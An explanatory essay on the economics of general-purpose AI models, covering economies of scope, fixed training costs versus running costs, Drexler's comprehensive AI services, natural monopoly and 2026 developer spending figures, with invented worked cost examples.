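# Economies of scope in general-purpose AI models and the commercial pressure toward generality

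## How general-purpose models are made, and the argument that cost favors them

A general-purpose model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be used for, or adapted to, many different tasks. For example, the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can each draft a letter, explain a blood test and fix a computer program. A narrow system, such as a program that reads number plates, performs one task or a small group of related tasks. For decades, nearly every AI system in practical use was narrow. Since about 2019, it has become normal to build language products on general models, even when the product performs only one task.

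One explanation of the change is economic. Training a capable model is expensive, and a company that trains one model for a hundred tasks pays for training only once. This is an example of economies of scope, which exist when making several products together costs less than making each separately. Some writers on AI conclude that such savings are enough to push companies toward general systems, even for work that a narrow system could do well. Their conclusion matters for safety policy because some proposals aim to get the benefits of AI from narrow systems without building highly general ones. If general systems are cheaper, those proposals have to work against companies' financial incentives.

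### What developers pay once and what they pay on every use

The first stage of making a model is pretraining. Developers gather an enormous body of text, often with images, audio and computer code, and train the model to predict parts of it that they have hidden, such as the next word of a sentence. The hidden parts serve as the right answers, so nobody has to label the data by hand, and training can use a large part of the public internet. This stage produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but is not yet much use to a customer.

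Pretraining is often the stage that needs the most computing and data, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that pretraining runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch, including computing, data and skilled staff, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

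The developer can then fine-tune the base model, which means training it further for a particular use. A developer might train a general model on a large collection of radiological images, or on examples of good answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, another form of fine-tuning, the developer has the model attempt tasks and adjusts it according to a score for each attempt. Often a developer can adapt the model to a new task without further training by giving it a written instruction, and almost the only expense is the time spent writing it.

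Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", often on a limited set of tasks. The student is cheaper to run and can also be cheap to make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who made highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. But distillation requires a teacher, so somebody must already have paid for the large model.

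All of these are fixed costs, which the developer pays once regardless of how much people use the model. Running the model (inference) adds a cost with each use, because every question and every page of output takes computing time on expensive chips. The cost of a single answer may be tiny, but it grows with the amount of work the model does. "Reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate steps before they reply, use considerably more computing per answer than models that reply at once.

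A developer pays for pretraining once per model and must pay again for a better base model, although further fine-tuning can keep an existing model up to date for a while. Pretraining is also not always the largest cost. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, says that 85% of the computing behind its coding model Composer 2.5 went into additional training on top of an openly available base. More of the recent progress in AI has come from fine-tuning and from extra computing at the time of use than from larger pretraining runs. A company can spread the cost of fine-tuning over many tasks if it makes the model better in general, but it cannot spread the cost of the computing used to answer one customer's question.

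### The base model, the deployed system and the firm

People who say that AI is becoming more general may mean any of three things, which need not occur together.

A specialized product can be built on a general base model, as Cursor did with Composer 2, the predecessor of Composer 2.5. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company compared several base models on their knowledge of code and how efficiently they run, and chose Kimi K2.5, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor then continued the pretraining on data that was mostly code, and followed it with reinforcement learning on realistic programming jobs. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* reports that co-founder Aman Sanger said of the resulting model, "It won't help you do your taxes." Sanger also said that the model had trained exclusively on code, and credited this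 narrow focus with making it smaller and cheaper. His claim of code-only training can apply only to the stages Cursor added, because the base model had learned from much broader data. Cursor got the benefit of that learning without paying to repeat it.

The deployed system, meaning the product the user receives, may itself be general. A person can ask ChatGPT, for example, to plan a trip and then, in the same window, to check a contract. ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and filters, so even a very general product need not consist of one model that does everything.

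Lastly, the firm may be general. Google offers Gemini 3 Pro for language, Veo 3 for making video and AlphaFold 3 for predicting the structure of biological molecules. These are separate models, and a company can share buildings, chips, engineers and customers among them without merging them into one. (How narrow AlphaFold 3 is depends on where one stands. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts it as general-purpose, since researchers can adapt models of its kind to a range of problems about molecules. Generality comes in degrees.)

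Much confusion comes from treating evidence about one of these as evidence about another. The success of a broad company shows little about whether broad models are cheap. Similarly, a range of narrow AI products may all run on a single very general model, so the product labels offer little reassurance to anyone worried about what that model could do.

### Drexler's services, and what happened instead

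The question took its present form in a debate about what advanced AI would look like. Much early writing on AI risk imagined a single, highly capable agent with its own goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a different picture, which he called "comprehensive AI services". He expected AI to keep developing as a growing collection of services, each built for a task. Largely separate systems would handle translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and computer security, and each would call on narrower systems for parts of its work. Together they could come to cover nearly every task people want done, including building new services, without any single system having to be general.

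He expected specialization because he saw knowledge as divided into largely unrelated blocks, so that a system learning organic chemistry would gain little from also learning financial management. Researchers at the time also had trouble getting skills to transfer even between similar video games. "Generality is a challenge, not a default," he wrote. Drexler (2018), in a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, had gone further. He doubted that training one system on everything was a coherent idea, and asked what single score could measure its progress in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots.

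Pretraining on text proved workable for much of that list. Predicting the next word is one objective with one score, and enough text will include both the chemistry and the Greek. The tennis is harder because little of it is in the text. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) dates the shift to 2019. Until then, this kind of training had been one specialty among several in language research. Soon afterwards, nearly all of the best language systems were adaptations of a handful of models, such as Google's BERT. The paper proposes calling such a base a "foundation model" rather than a "general-purpose model", because the second name hides the fact that the model is unfinished and needs adapting before it can do a particular job.

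Drexler's timing was unlucky. Matthew Barnett's reply, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, points out that the report appeared only months after fine-tuning became popular for language models and shortly before OpenAI released GPT-2. Drexler did consider shared costs. He noted that critics expected separate systems to be expensive to develop, and he calculated that if a developer pools the experience of N self-driving cars to train one driver for all of them, the training cost per car falls to 1/N. Because those cars all do the same job, this is an economy of scale, in which the average cost falls as a company makes more of the same product. The newer argument spreads the training cost over different jobs, and Barnett's post uses it to argue against the expectation that companies would automate the economy one task at a time.

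Drexler's picture has held up better than this may suggest. He thought a translation service would work best if it drew on broad knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, and that such a service could still do nothing except translate. Composer 2 fits that description well enough, with code in place of translation. Drexler did not foresee how many services would start from the same few base models.

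### The argument in five premises

Put as strictly as possible, the case that cost favors generality runs as follows.

1. Training a capable model has a large fixed cost, and a developer can share that cost across many tasks.
2. Training on many tasks improves performance on each of them, or at least does not harm it.
3. The resulting savings exceed the extra cost of running a general model where a narrower one would do.
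4. A firm keeps these savings only if the system it deploys is itself general.
5. Firms follow cost, and public policy does not outweigh it.

Therefore markets will supply general systems even for uses where narrow ones suffice.

Few dispute that training is expensive. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), a study of what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same models, observes that developers can justify the resources a foundation model takes only by using it repeatedly. But those uses could all be for one purpose, in which case the saving has nothing to do with generality. The argument that cost favors general models also requires that building a narrow system from scratch be expensive. If a small model trained for a few thousand dollars can do the task, using a general model instead saves very little.

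The premise about performance also bears on cost. Suppose that learning poetry makes a model slightly worse at accounting. The developer can usually make up the loss with a larger model or a longer training run, but the expense reduces what it saved by sharing one model between the two tasks. If learning poetry improves the model's accounting, the saving grows.

Running costs can favor narrow systems. A general-purpose model avoids the fixed cost of training a separate system, but any extra cost per answer adds up with use. If a narrow system is cheaper to run, then at some volume the savings will cover the cost of training it. This part of the argument therefore can't be settled in principle, since a general model could easily be cheaper for a tool that a few hundred lawyers consult but more expensive for one that sorts every email in the world.

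The weakest step is probably the fourth, which moves from the base model to the deployed system. Cursor started with a general base model, shared in the savings, and sold a product that does one kind of work. It reports that the product costs less to serve than the prices competitors charge for leading general models, though this compares one company's costs with other companies' prices and so proves less than it seems to. If many firms can do the same, the argument supports only a narrower conclusion, that markets will supply general base models and deployed systems will be as broad or as narrow as customers like. That may still worry people who are concerned that highly general models exist at all, but it should be much less worrying to people concerned about what ordinary users can get a system to do.

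The earlier premises concern engineering, but the last is a prediction about behavior. Firms care about cost, but they also pay for reliability, speed and their customers' confidence, any of which might favor a narrow product that costs more. Governments can also change the costs, for instance by making developers liable for harm that their general models do. The prediction is that these factors will not be enough to stop firms from choosing general models.

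The argument is often accompanied by a further claim, which needs separate support, that the structure of costs explains the drive toward generality better than the requirements of economic growth do. The growth account draws on "weak links" models like that of the economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in which the tasks that AI cannot do hold back the whole economy, so large gains require AI that can do nearly every task. Yet an economy could in principle automate nearly everything with thousands of narrow systems, as Drexler imagined, so the need for growth gives no reason to prefer one general model, while cost might. Even if all five premises of the argument are true, however, growth could still be the better explanation if the prospect of automating the whole economy persuades investors to pay for pretraining.

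## Economies of scope and how to measure them

The standard definition of economies of scope comes from the economists Panzar and Willig (1981), in *Economies of scope*. Let C(q1, q2) be the lowest cost at which one firm can make a quantity q1 of one product and a quantity q2 of another. Economies of scope exist when

C(q1, q2) < C(q1, 0) + C(0, q2)

The left side is the cost of making both products in one firm, and the right side is the cost of making the same quantities in two single-product firms. Prices and profits do not appear, so a firm can have large economies of scope and still lose money.

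Panzar and Willig traced the saving to inputs that products can share. Koh and Raval (2025), in *Economies of Scope from Shared Inputs*, find that economies of scope exist only if different production lines use some of the same inputs. A shared input may be a machine, a management team, a brand or a body of knowledge. Knowledge Problem's *Economies of Scope Are Underappreciated* gives the example of early electric companies. When factories began to run electric motors, mostly in the daytime, the companies could supply them from generators and lines they already had.

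Those generators could serve an extra market only because its customers used power at a different time of day. Knowledge has no such limit, because a firm can use the same design in several products at once. Ding (2023) studied shared knowledge in American manufacturing and found economies of scope clustered in the industries that rely on it most, such as electronics, aerospace and medical equipment. A trained AI model is more like knowledge than like a generator, because its developer can copy it at almost no cost and use the copies for different tasks, although every copy needs chips to run on.

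In *Modelling Cost Complementarities in Terms of Joint Production*, Nehring and Puppe treat the saving from making two products together as the cost of the inputs that both require. They use the example of BMW, which pays its overheads once for the whole firm, pays to develop each product line and each model within it, and then has a unit cost for every car. Two models in the same line share the overheads and the cost of developing the line.

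To compare savings of different sizes, economists divide the saving by the joint cost:

degree of scope economies = [C(q1, 0) + C(0, q2) − C(q1, q2)] / C(q1, q2)

If two products cost $60m each to make separately and $100m in total to make together, the saving is $20m and the degree of economies of scope is 0.2, meaning separate production would cost 20% more. A degree of zero means joint production saves nothing, and a negative degree means making the products separately is cheaper. According to Macmillan's economics textbook, the measure applies only to particular quantities, so a firm may have economies of scope at one level of output and lose them at another.

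### Scale and bundling

As with Drexler's self-driving cars, sharing a large fixed cost can produce economies of scale without any economies of scope. Economies of scale can exist even where combining products is wasteful. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, gives an example from the economist William Sharkey in which the cost is q1 + q2 + (q1 × q2)^(1/3). Making one unit of each product costs 3. Making eight units of each costs 20, less than eight times as much, so there are economies of scale. But two specialized firms could make the same output for a total of 16, because the last term in the formula is a cost of combining the products and disappears when a firm makes only one of them. The counterpart in AI would be a model that costs more to train or run because it does several kinds of work.

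Nehring and Puppe work out when the two effects can be separated completely. One condition is that once a firm has started making a product, making more of it does not further reduce the cost of its other products. They think this condition often holds for research spending. It roughly holds for AI models too, because answering another billion legal questions does not make a model much cheaper to adapt to medicine. It does not hold exactly, because developers can train on records of how people use their products.

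Bundling is easy to mistake for economies of scope because in both cases one company sells many things. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, describe its appeal as one-stop shopping, where customers spend less time searching and related products work better together. They call these benefits "demand-side economies of scope", but Panzar and Willig's inequality concerns only the cost of supply. An office suite with a built-in chatbot might sell better than the two products apart even if combining them saved the supplier nothing. If convenience were the only appeal of general AI products, a company could provide it with a collection of narrow models under a single login.

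### The three costs of a foundation model

A revised version of *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost of a foundation model into pretraining, fine-tuning and running. It counts fine-tuning as a separate fixed cost for each area where somebody wants to use the model.

Fine-tuning should cost much less than pretraining because it takes less time, data and computing. The data may be expensive, since people often have to label it, but a business that wants to adapt a model usually has relevant data already. A healthcare provider, for example, could use its records of past treatments.

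Economies of scope arise when a developer fine-tunes an existing model for a new area instead of paying to build another. Korinek and Vipra point out that one model can copyedit, plan holidays, look for errors in computer code and give health advice, and they write that economies of scope "are expected to be very large". They infer this from the range of uses and do not calculate a degree of scope economies, which would require knowing the cost of building a separate system of equal quality for each use.

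The 2023 version used the term in two ways. Its summary mentioned "some economies of scope" and described one company making several foundation models for different uses more cheaply than several companies could. The body called the economies "significant" and described one model with many uses. Both situations satisfy Panzar and Willig's inequality, but only savings from sharing one model give a company a reason to make its models general.

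### A worked example

The following example and its costs are invented. A company wants AI systems for a number of tasks and can get them in two ways, which give equally good results. A "call" is one request to a model.

| | One general model | Separate narrow models |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training cost | $2,000m | None |
| Further cost for each task | $10m to adapt | $150m to train |
| Running cost per thousand calls | $3 | $1 |

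If there are 20 tasks and we ignore running costs for now, the general model costs $2,000m plus 20 × $10m, or $2,200m. The narrow models together cost 20 × $150m, or $3,000m. The general model therefore saves $800m. Dividing this saving by the joint cost of $2,200m gives a degree of scope economies of 0.36.

With only two tasks, the general model would cost far more than separate narrow models, at $2,020m against $300m. Each task saves $140m, the difference between training a narrow model and adapting the general one, so the general model is cheaper only once these savings exceed $2,000m. It is still slightly more expensive with 14 tasks, at $2,140m against $2,100m, but cheaper from the 15th task onward, at $2,150m against $2,250m.

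Nehring and Puppe argue that the saving from combining two products typically shrinks as a firm's range grows, because the firm has already paid for more of the inputs they share. In the example, by contrast, no pair of tasks produces any saving by itself, and neither does any group of 14, because nobody needs a $2,000m model for a single task. A researcher who tested the tasks two at a time would find no economies of scope.

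In this measure, C stands for the lowest possible cost. A company with five tasks would train five narrow models for 750 rather than one general model for 2,050. Combining the tasks would neither save nor lose it money, so its degree of scope economies is zero. Comparing the two methods directly gives (750 − 2,050) / 2,050, or −0.63. This is not a diseconomy of scope, because the negative figure reflects only the general model's inefficiency as a method of production.

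Running costs work against the general model, which costs $2 more per thousand calls, or $2m more per billion. For 20 tasks, each with the same number of calls, the totals are:

| Calls per task | General model | Narrow models | Saving divided by cost of general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,200m | $3,000m | 0.36 |
| 10 billion | $2,800m | $3,200m | 0.14 |
| 20 billion | $3,400m | $3,400m | 0 |
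| 30 billion | $4,000m | $3,600m | −0.10 |

The break-even volume is 20 billion calls per task, where the general model's extra running cost equals the $800m saved on training. Above that volume, narrow models are cheaper.

The same reasoning works for any set of costs. Let F be the cost of pretraining, n the number of tasks, a the cost of adapting the general model to one task, and b the cost of training a narrow model for one task. Let v be the number of calls per task, g the running cost of a call to the general model, and s the running cost of a call to a narrow one. The general model is cheaper when

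F + n(a + gv) < n(b + sv)

Dividing by n and rearranging gives

F/n + (g − s)v < b − a

The left side is each task's share of the pretraining cost plus the extra cost of running the general model for that task. The right side is what the company saves on each task by adapting a model it already has instead of training a new one. In the example, with money in millions of dollars and calls in billions, the inequality becomes 2,000/n + 2v < 140. Setting n to 20 gives v < 20, as in the table.

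The break-even volume rises with the number of tasks, from about 3 billion calls per task with 15 tasks to 45 billion with 40 and 60 billion with 100. It cannot exceed 70 billion, because even if each task's share of pretraining shrank to nothing, the $140m saved on training would cover the extra running cost of only 70 billion calls. If the company already has the general model, the break-even volume is 70 billion regardless of the number of tasks. If the general model costs no more to run than a narrow one, high volume is no reason to switch to narrow models, and only the number of tasks matters.

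The result is also sensitive to the cost of training narrow models. If each cost $50m instead of $150m, the general model would save $40m per task and would have to cover more than 50 tasks to be cheaper overall, even ignoring running costs.

### Cases that are hard to classify

A company that trains 20 separate narrow models with the same chips and engineers has economies of scope if this costs less than having 20 companies train one model each, even though none of its models is general. Koh and Raval measured this kind of sharing using 1970s surveys of large American manufacturers. About two-thirds of the firms reported capital and management that served more than one line of business. Koh and Raval estimated that halving the shared inputs would reduce the average multi-product firm's output by 3.4%. When they simulated mergers between firms with no products in common, pooling the shared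 inputs raised revenue by an average of 1.5% to 2.4%. These effects are modest, but manufacturers from the 1970s may be a poor guide to companies whose main assets are chips and specialized staff.

A company that makes several narrow models can share resources among them, which weakens the case for a general model. Suppose that in the worked example this sharing cuts the cost of each narrow model from $150m to $120m and leaves the cost of the general model unchanged. Twenty narrow models then cost $2,400m in one company, compared with $3,000m in 20 separate companies, so the degree of scope economies is 0.25. The general model's advantage falls from $800m to $200m, and it needs 19 tasks instead of 15 to become cheaper. Comparing a general model with narrow models from separate companies therefore overstates what generality saves, and a fairer comparison is with one company that shares resources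 efficiently among its narrow models.

A company might also offer several narrow models through one app. Users would see a single assistant, and the system would be general even though none of its models was. The company would spread the cost of the interface, billing and sales across the models, but it would still have to train each one, so the training bill in the original example would remain at $3,000m. It would also need a way to send each request to the right model.

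Combining two tasks saves nothing if they share no inputs, as may be the case for reading number plates and forecasting floods. This is true even if one model does both. If the model has to grow by as much as the second task would have needed alone, the developer still pays the full cost of each task.

It is hard to tell from a task's description what it shares with other tasks. Planning a holiday and finding errors in code look unrelated, but Vipra and Korinek give them as examples of what one language model can do with relatively minor changes. The worked example assumes, as Drexler did not, that such tasks overlap heavily, because it keeps the cost of pretraining at $2,000m whether the model serves 15 tasks or 20. If each added task instead raised the cost of pretraining by $140m and needed $10m for adaptation, it would cost $150m, the same as a narrow model, and adding tasks would never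 make the general model more attractive. How much the cost of pretraining rises with the number of tasks has to be measured, because it doesn't follow from the definition of economies of scope.

### Natural monopoly

Large shared costs lead some economists to expect a single supplier. A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more firms could, however they divided the output. As Joskow explains, costs with this property are "subadditive." Subadditivity is a stricter condition than economies of scope, which only require one firm to be cheaper than separate firms that each make one product. Under subadditivity, one firm must also be cheaper than, for instance, two firms that each make half of every product. A natural monopoly in several products therefore requires both economies of scope and some form of economies of scale.

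The worked example meets the condition if running costs are ignored. One firm can serve all 20 tasks for $2,200m. Two firms that each trained a general model and served half the customers for every task would spend $4,400m. The cheapest way to divide the work, with 19 tasks going to a firm with a general model and one to a specialist, costs $2,340m.

At 30 billion calls per task, however, narrow models are cheaper. Because they share nothing in the original example, 20 specialized firms could do the work for the same total cost as one firm. Having two firms train narrow models for the same task would still be wasteful, so each task might have its own monopolist. But a single company would gain no cost advantage by holding all 20 monopolies.

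In 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead, Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tended toward natural monopoly. They reasoned that a single producer would be most efficient, because several companies training large models for the same tasks would duplicate costs, but that this producer would also have considerable market power. They expected more competition among less advanced models.

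By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and the revised paper described "fierce competition", with prices that many observers thought barely covered running costs. Korinek and Vipra still considered concentration a serious future risk. As the cost of training a leading model rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. But more capable models enlarge the market, and Korinek and Vipra were unsure whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

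Joskow stresses that subadditive costs need not produce a monopoly, so the persistence of several competitors does not prove that costs favor dividing the market. The outcome also depends on how firms respond to one another and on sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. If firms can enter and leave without loss, the threat of new rivals may keep even a sole supplier from charging more than it needs to cover its costs. Pretraining fits this condition poorly, because a developer that leaves can rent out or sell its chips but cannot recover what it spent on computing for a model that rivals have since surpassed.

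A market with several suppliers can still favor general models. Ignoring running costs again, the two firms that each serve half the customers for all 20 tasks together spend twice as much on training as a single supplier would. But each pays $2,200m for a general model and would pay $3,000m for a full set of narrow ones, so each still has a reason to prefer generality.

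## Spreading the fixed cost of training over many tasks

The case for generality starts from the premise that training a capable model has a large fixed cost, which a developer can spread over many tasks. Accounts that AI companies published in 2026 leave little doubt that the cost is large. It is harder to check how much of it tasks can share, because the accounts don't separate spending that helps every task from spending that helps only one.

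### Barnett's trillion-dollar example

Matthew Barnett illustrated the point with invented numbers in a 2023 reply to Drexler. If automating each task, such as translating documents, stacking boxes or driving cars, cost $1 trillion, companies would start with the most profitable tasks and reach the others only as the economy grew rich enough to pay for them. If instead a general model cost $999 billion and adapting it to each task cost another $1 billion, the first task would still cost $1 trillion, but every later one would cost only $1 billion.

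Ten tasks then cost $1.009 trillion instead of $10 trillion. Barnett infers that the economy could go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything. A task worth $5 billion would never justify spending $1 trillion, but it becomes worth automating once somebody has built the general model.

These numbers strongly favor generality because the general model costs no more than a single narrow system. In the previous section's worked example, the general model costs as much to train as 13 narrow ones and needs 15 tasks to be cheaper, while Barnett's needs only two. His example therefore assumes that doing one task well takes nearly as much training as doing all of them. That is plausible for running a company, where a hard decision may draw on knowledge of almost anything, but implausible for reading number plates. Barnett says that training a separate model for each task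 could make sense when training budgets were tiny, as most were in 2018.

He also doesn't expect a single jump, since GPT-3 was more general than GPT-2 but still couldn't do everything. But he guessed that only five to ten orders of magnitude of training compute separate a model that can automate a few valuable tasks from one that can automate nearly all of them. That is still a factor of 100,000 to 10 billion. Josh You estimates that Anthropic has been quadrupling its spending on compute every year (*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). At that pace, spending alone would take about eight years to grow 100,000-fold and nearly 17 to grow 10-billion-fold. Better chips and methods would shorten the wait, although no company can quadruple its spending indefinitely.

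Barnett expects only a few developers of base models because of this fixed cost. He thinks a developer with a hundredth of the leader's resources would have practically no customers. Figures for 2025 from Epoch AI, a research group, fit this fairly well. Anthropic spent about $4.1bn on computing for research and development and had revenue of $4.5bn. MiniMax, a smaller Chinese developer, spent $142m and had revenue of $53m over nine months. At an annual rate, it spent about a twentieth as much as Anthropic and had about a sixtieth of the revenue. However, revenue understates the influence of developers that let others download their models, as Moonshot did with the model underlying Cursor's products.

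Barnett still expects specialized systems, because general models cost more to run. After adapting a model to a task, a company will want to compress it as much as it can while keeping the results acceptable. An AI chief executive might need all of the model's generality, while an AI translator could probably do without most of it. On this view, most specialized systems would derive from a few general models, and a flaw in one of those models could spread through much of the economy.

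### Hanson's case against lumps

The economist Robin Hanson took a very different view when Drexler's report was new. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he distinguishes lumpy innovation from lumpy tasks. Innovation is lumpy if a few big advances account for most progress, which Hanson thinks is rare. Tasks are lumpy if doing many of them in one system is much more efficient than dividing them among several.

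Drexler had argued that AI tasks could be divided. Critics whom Hanson quotes replied that many complex tasks can't be divided neatly, and that services needing similar faculties would be more efficient as one system. Hanson compares this view to Marx and Engels's expectation that capitalism would end in a few giant companies, a kind of forecast often justified by efficiency. But economists who study whether firms make or buy what they need have found limits to how large firms can efficiently grow. Firms tend to benefit from making something in-house when it needs close coordination with their main decisions, or when a contract with an outsider would be hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson thinks people who expect one unified AI are repeating an old mistake about firms, and another about how easily programmers can build large software without internal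 structure.

Hanson's comparison applies better to the companies that sell AI services than to the base models they use. A base model's developer can sell access to thousands of small firms under ordinary contracts, and each firm can specialize while paying only a small part of the cost of pretraining. So Hanson could be right about firms and products while Barnett is right about base models. Even if innovation comes in small steps, as Hanson believes, a developer may still have to combine hundreds of them in one expensive training run.

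### How large the fixed cost is

Developers spend most of their R&D computing budget on small steps rather than on the final runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' total spending on R&D computing with the cost of their final runs. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they took the totals from documents published for the companies' January 2026 share sales. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the amount of computing each model needed, the price of renting chips and how fully training usually uses them.

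| Company and period | R&D computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141m | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216m | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, for training data that other models generated, and for models the companies never released. By these estimates, counting only the final run understates the cost of development by a factor of four to ten. The margins of error are wide, and MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that accounts for about 40% of the company's final training. Hailuo also illustrates that a company selling many kinds of AI may not spread the cost of one pretraining run across all of them.

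If most of the cost lies in finding out what works, a follower can avoid much of it by learning from the leader. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. They would expect followers to spend a larger share of their budgets on final training runs, as MiniMax does, though it is not clear that Z.ai does. Data from only three companies is weak evidence. But to the extent that followers do learn this way, a developer's fixed spending benefits its competitors as well as its own products.

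Development also costs a great deal compared with running the models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1bn on R&D computing and $2.7bn on inference in 2025, though both figures rest on press reports. Z.ai spent $183m on R&D and $9m on inference in the first half of 2025. OpenAI split its computing about equally between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), after giving R&D the larger share in 2024.

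Anthropic published official figures in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before its public share sale. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9bn on computing in the first half of 2026 and estimated that serving customers took less than a third of it. A November amendment added the third quarter, when spending on computing and infrastructure reached $9.863bn, according to Sacra's investor profile *Anthropic*. About $5.0bn of this went on computing bought at short notice. Such computing costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Some of the recent increase in spending therefore reflects a shortage of chips rather than the amount of computing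 a good model needs.

Spreading a fixed cost should raise revenue per dollar spent on computing as sales grow. According to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, this figure rose from $0.69 in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, when the expensive short-term computing came in. But the same rise would have occurred if Anthropic had only sold more programming help to more programmers, which would be an economy of scale. To find economies of scope in the accounts, one would need to know how much each additional kind of work added to costs, which these figures don't show.

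Rijo reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4bn, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. According to Sacra, about half falls due before 2031 and most of the rest by 2045. Tully calculates that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of the $630bn in its main infrastructure deals. A company with such obligations has a strong reason to find enough work for its chips. A general model lets it look for customers in almost any industry, though a large enough collection of narrow models could also keep the chips in use.

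### Which costs tasks really share

Pretraining is the clearest shared cost, since the language ability and general knowledge it produces help with almost every task. Many experiments are shared costs too, because a better way of filtering data or keeping chips in use improves the model for every user. Chips and data centers are also shared, since they can serve different customers from one moment to the next.

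Other costs are specific to one task or a few related ones. A developer that wants a model to review contracts may have to pay lawyers to write and grade examples. Reinforcement learning requires training environments, which are simulated settings for the model to practice in, such as a copy of an accounting program with invoices to enter. The developer also needs evaluations to check whether the model does the work well enough, and a good test of bookkeeping is not much use for checking medical advice.

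Epoch AI's figures give only a rough upper limit on what companies pay outsiders for such things. MiniMax spent $86m of its $314m in expenses (27%) on things other than computing and staff, and Z.ai spent $48m of its $312m (15%). Those sums also include the companies' other purchases, such as advertising. They exclude the pay of employees who build evaluations and the computing for task-specific training, which made up most of the total for Cursor's Composer 2.5.

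High task-specific costs weaken the case for general models less than one might expect, because narrow models need examples and tests too. Suppose each task in the worked example requires another $90m of expert data, environments and evaluations with either kind of model. Twenty tasks then cost $4,000m with the general model and $4,800m with narrow ones. The general model still saves $800m and still becomes cheaper at the 15th task. The degree of scope economies falls from 0.36 to 0.20 only because the same saving is now a smaller share of the total cost.

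Task-specific costs weaken Barnett's prediction of sudden automation much more than they weaken the case for general models. If half of his $1 trillion per task went to data and environments useful only for that task, the general model would reduce the cost of the next task to about $500 billion, not $1 billion. Companies would prefer the general model but would still have to automate the economy gradually, beginning with the most valuable tasks.

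A company can use the same chips and engineers for several narrow models, but if it trains them from scratch, each needs its own pretraining run. If final training runs use only about a tenth of R&D computing, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the costs that only a general model can spread over many tasks may be much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

Training costs could still determine whether a company builds one general model or many narrow ones, because it must pay for a separate training run for each model. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500m in total. Training a hundred narrow models at $500m each would cost $50bn, roughly what Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spend on all its computing in 2026. At $5m each, the hundred models would cost the same as OpenAI's 2024 runs.

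### When models last only months

Spreading a fixed cost over many tasks is less attractive if the company has to keep paying it. In mid-September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the overall index in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By November 17, Epoch AI had already tested their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, according to its *Our latest work*. If a developer replaces its model every few months, training may seem like a running cost.

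Frequent replacement can favor the general model if each new version requires new pretraining, which is not always the case. A narrow model that is cheaper to run needs time to recover the cost of its separate training. In the original worked example with 20 tasks, narrow models become cheaper after 20 billion calls per task, which takes 20 months if each task receives a billion calls a month. A company that replaces all its models after 12 months pays $2,920m for the general model, including running costs, and $3,240m for the narrow ones. If both kinds last 24 months, the narrow models are cheaper, at $3,480m against $3,640m.

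The objection is stronger where a narrow system would outlast several general ones. A program that reads number plates needs little updating as long as the plates stay the same. But a company with no use for a better general model can also keep its old one, provided it has its own copy or the developer continues to offer it. The cost of upgrading should therefore be assigned to the tasks that benefit from it. Any company that upgrades still has to repeat some of the adaptation and testing. At $10m per task, this would add $200m for the 20 tasks in the worked example.

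Competition makes a model's short life more expensive for its developer. Sacra describes customers who use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which is better. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices on new versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600m between the second and third quarters. A developer with only a few months to earn back the cost of a model gains from selling it to programmers, lawyers and biologists at the same time instead of winning over one profession after another, so breadth may be worth more when models age quickly.

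### The falling cost of a fixed ability

A small, cheap model may now be able to do a task that required a leading model last year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75% of the questions in a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents a question.

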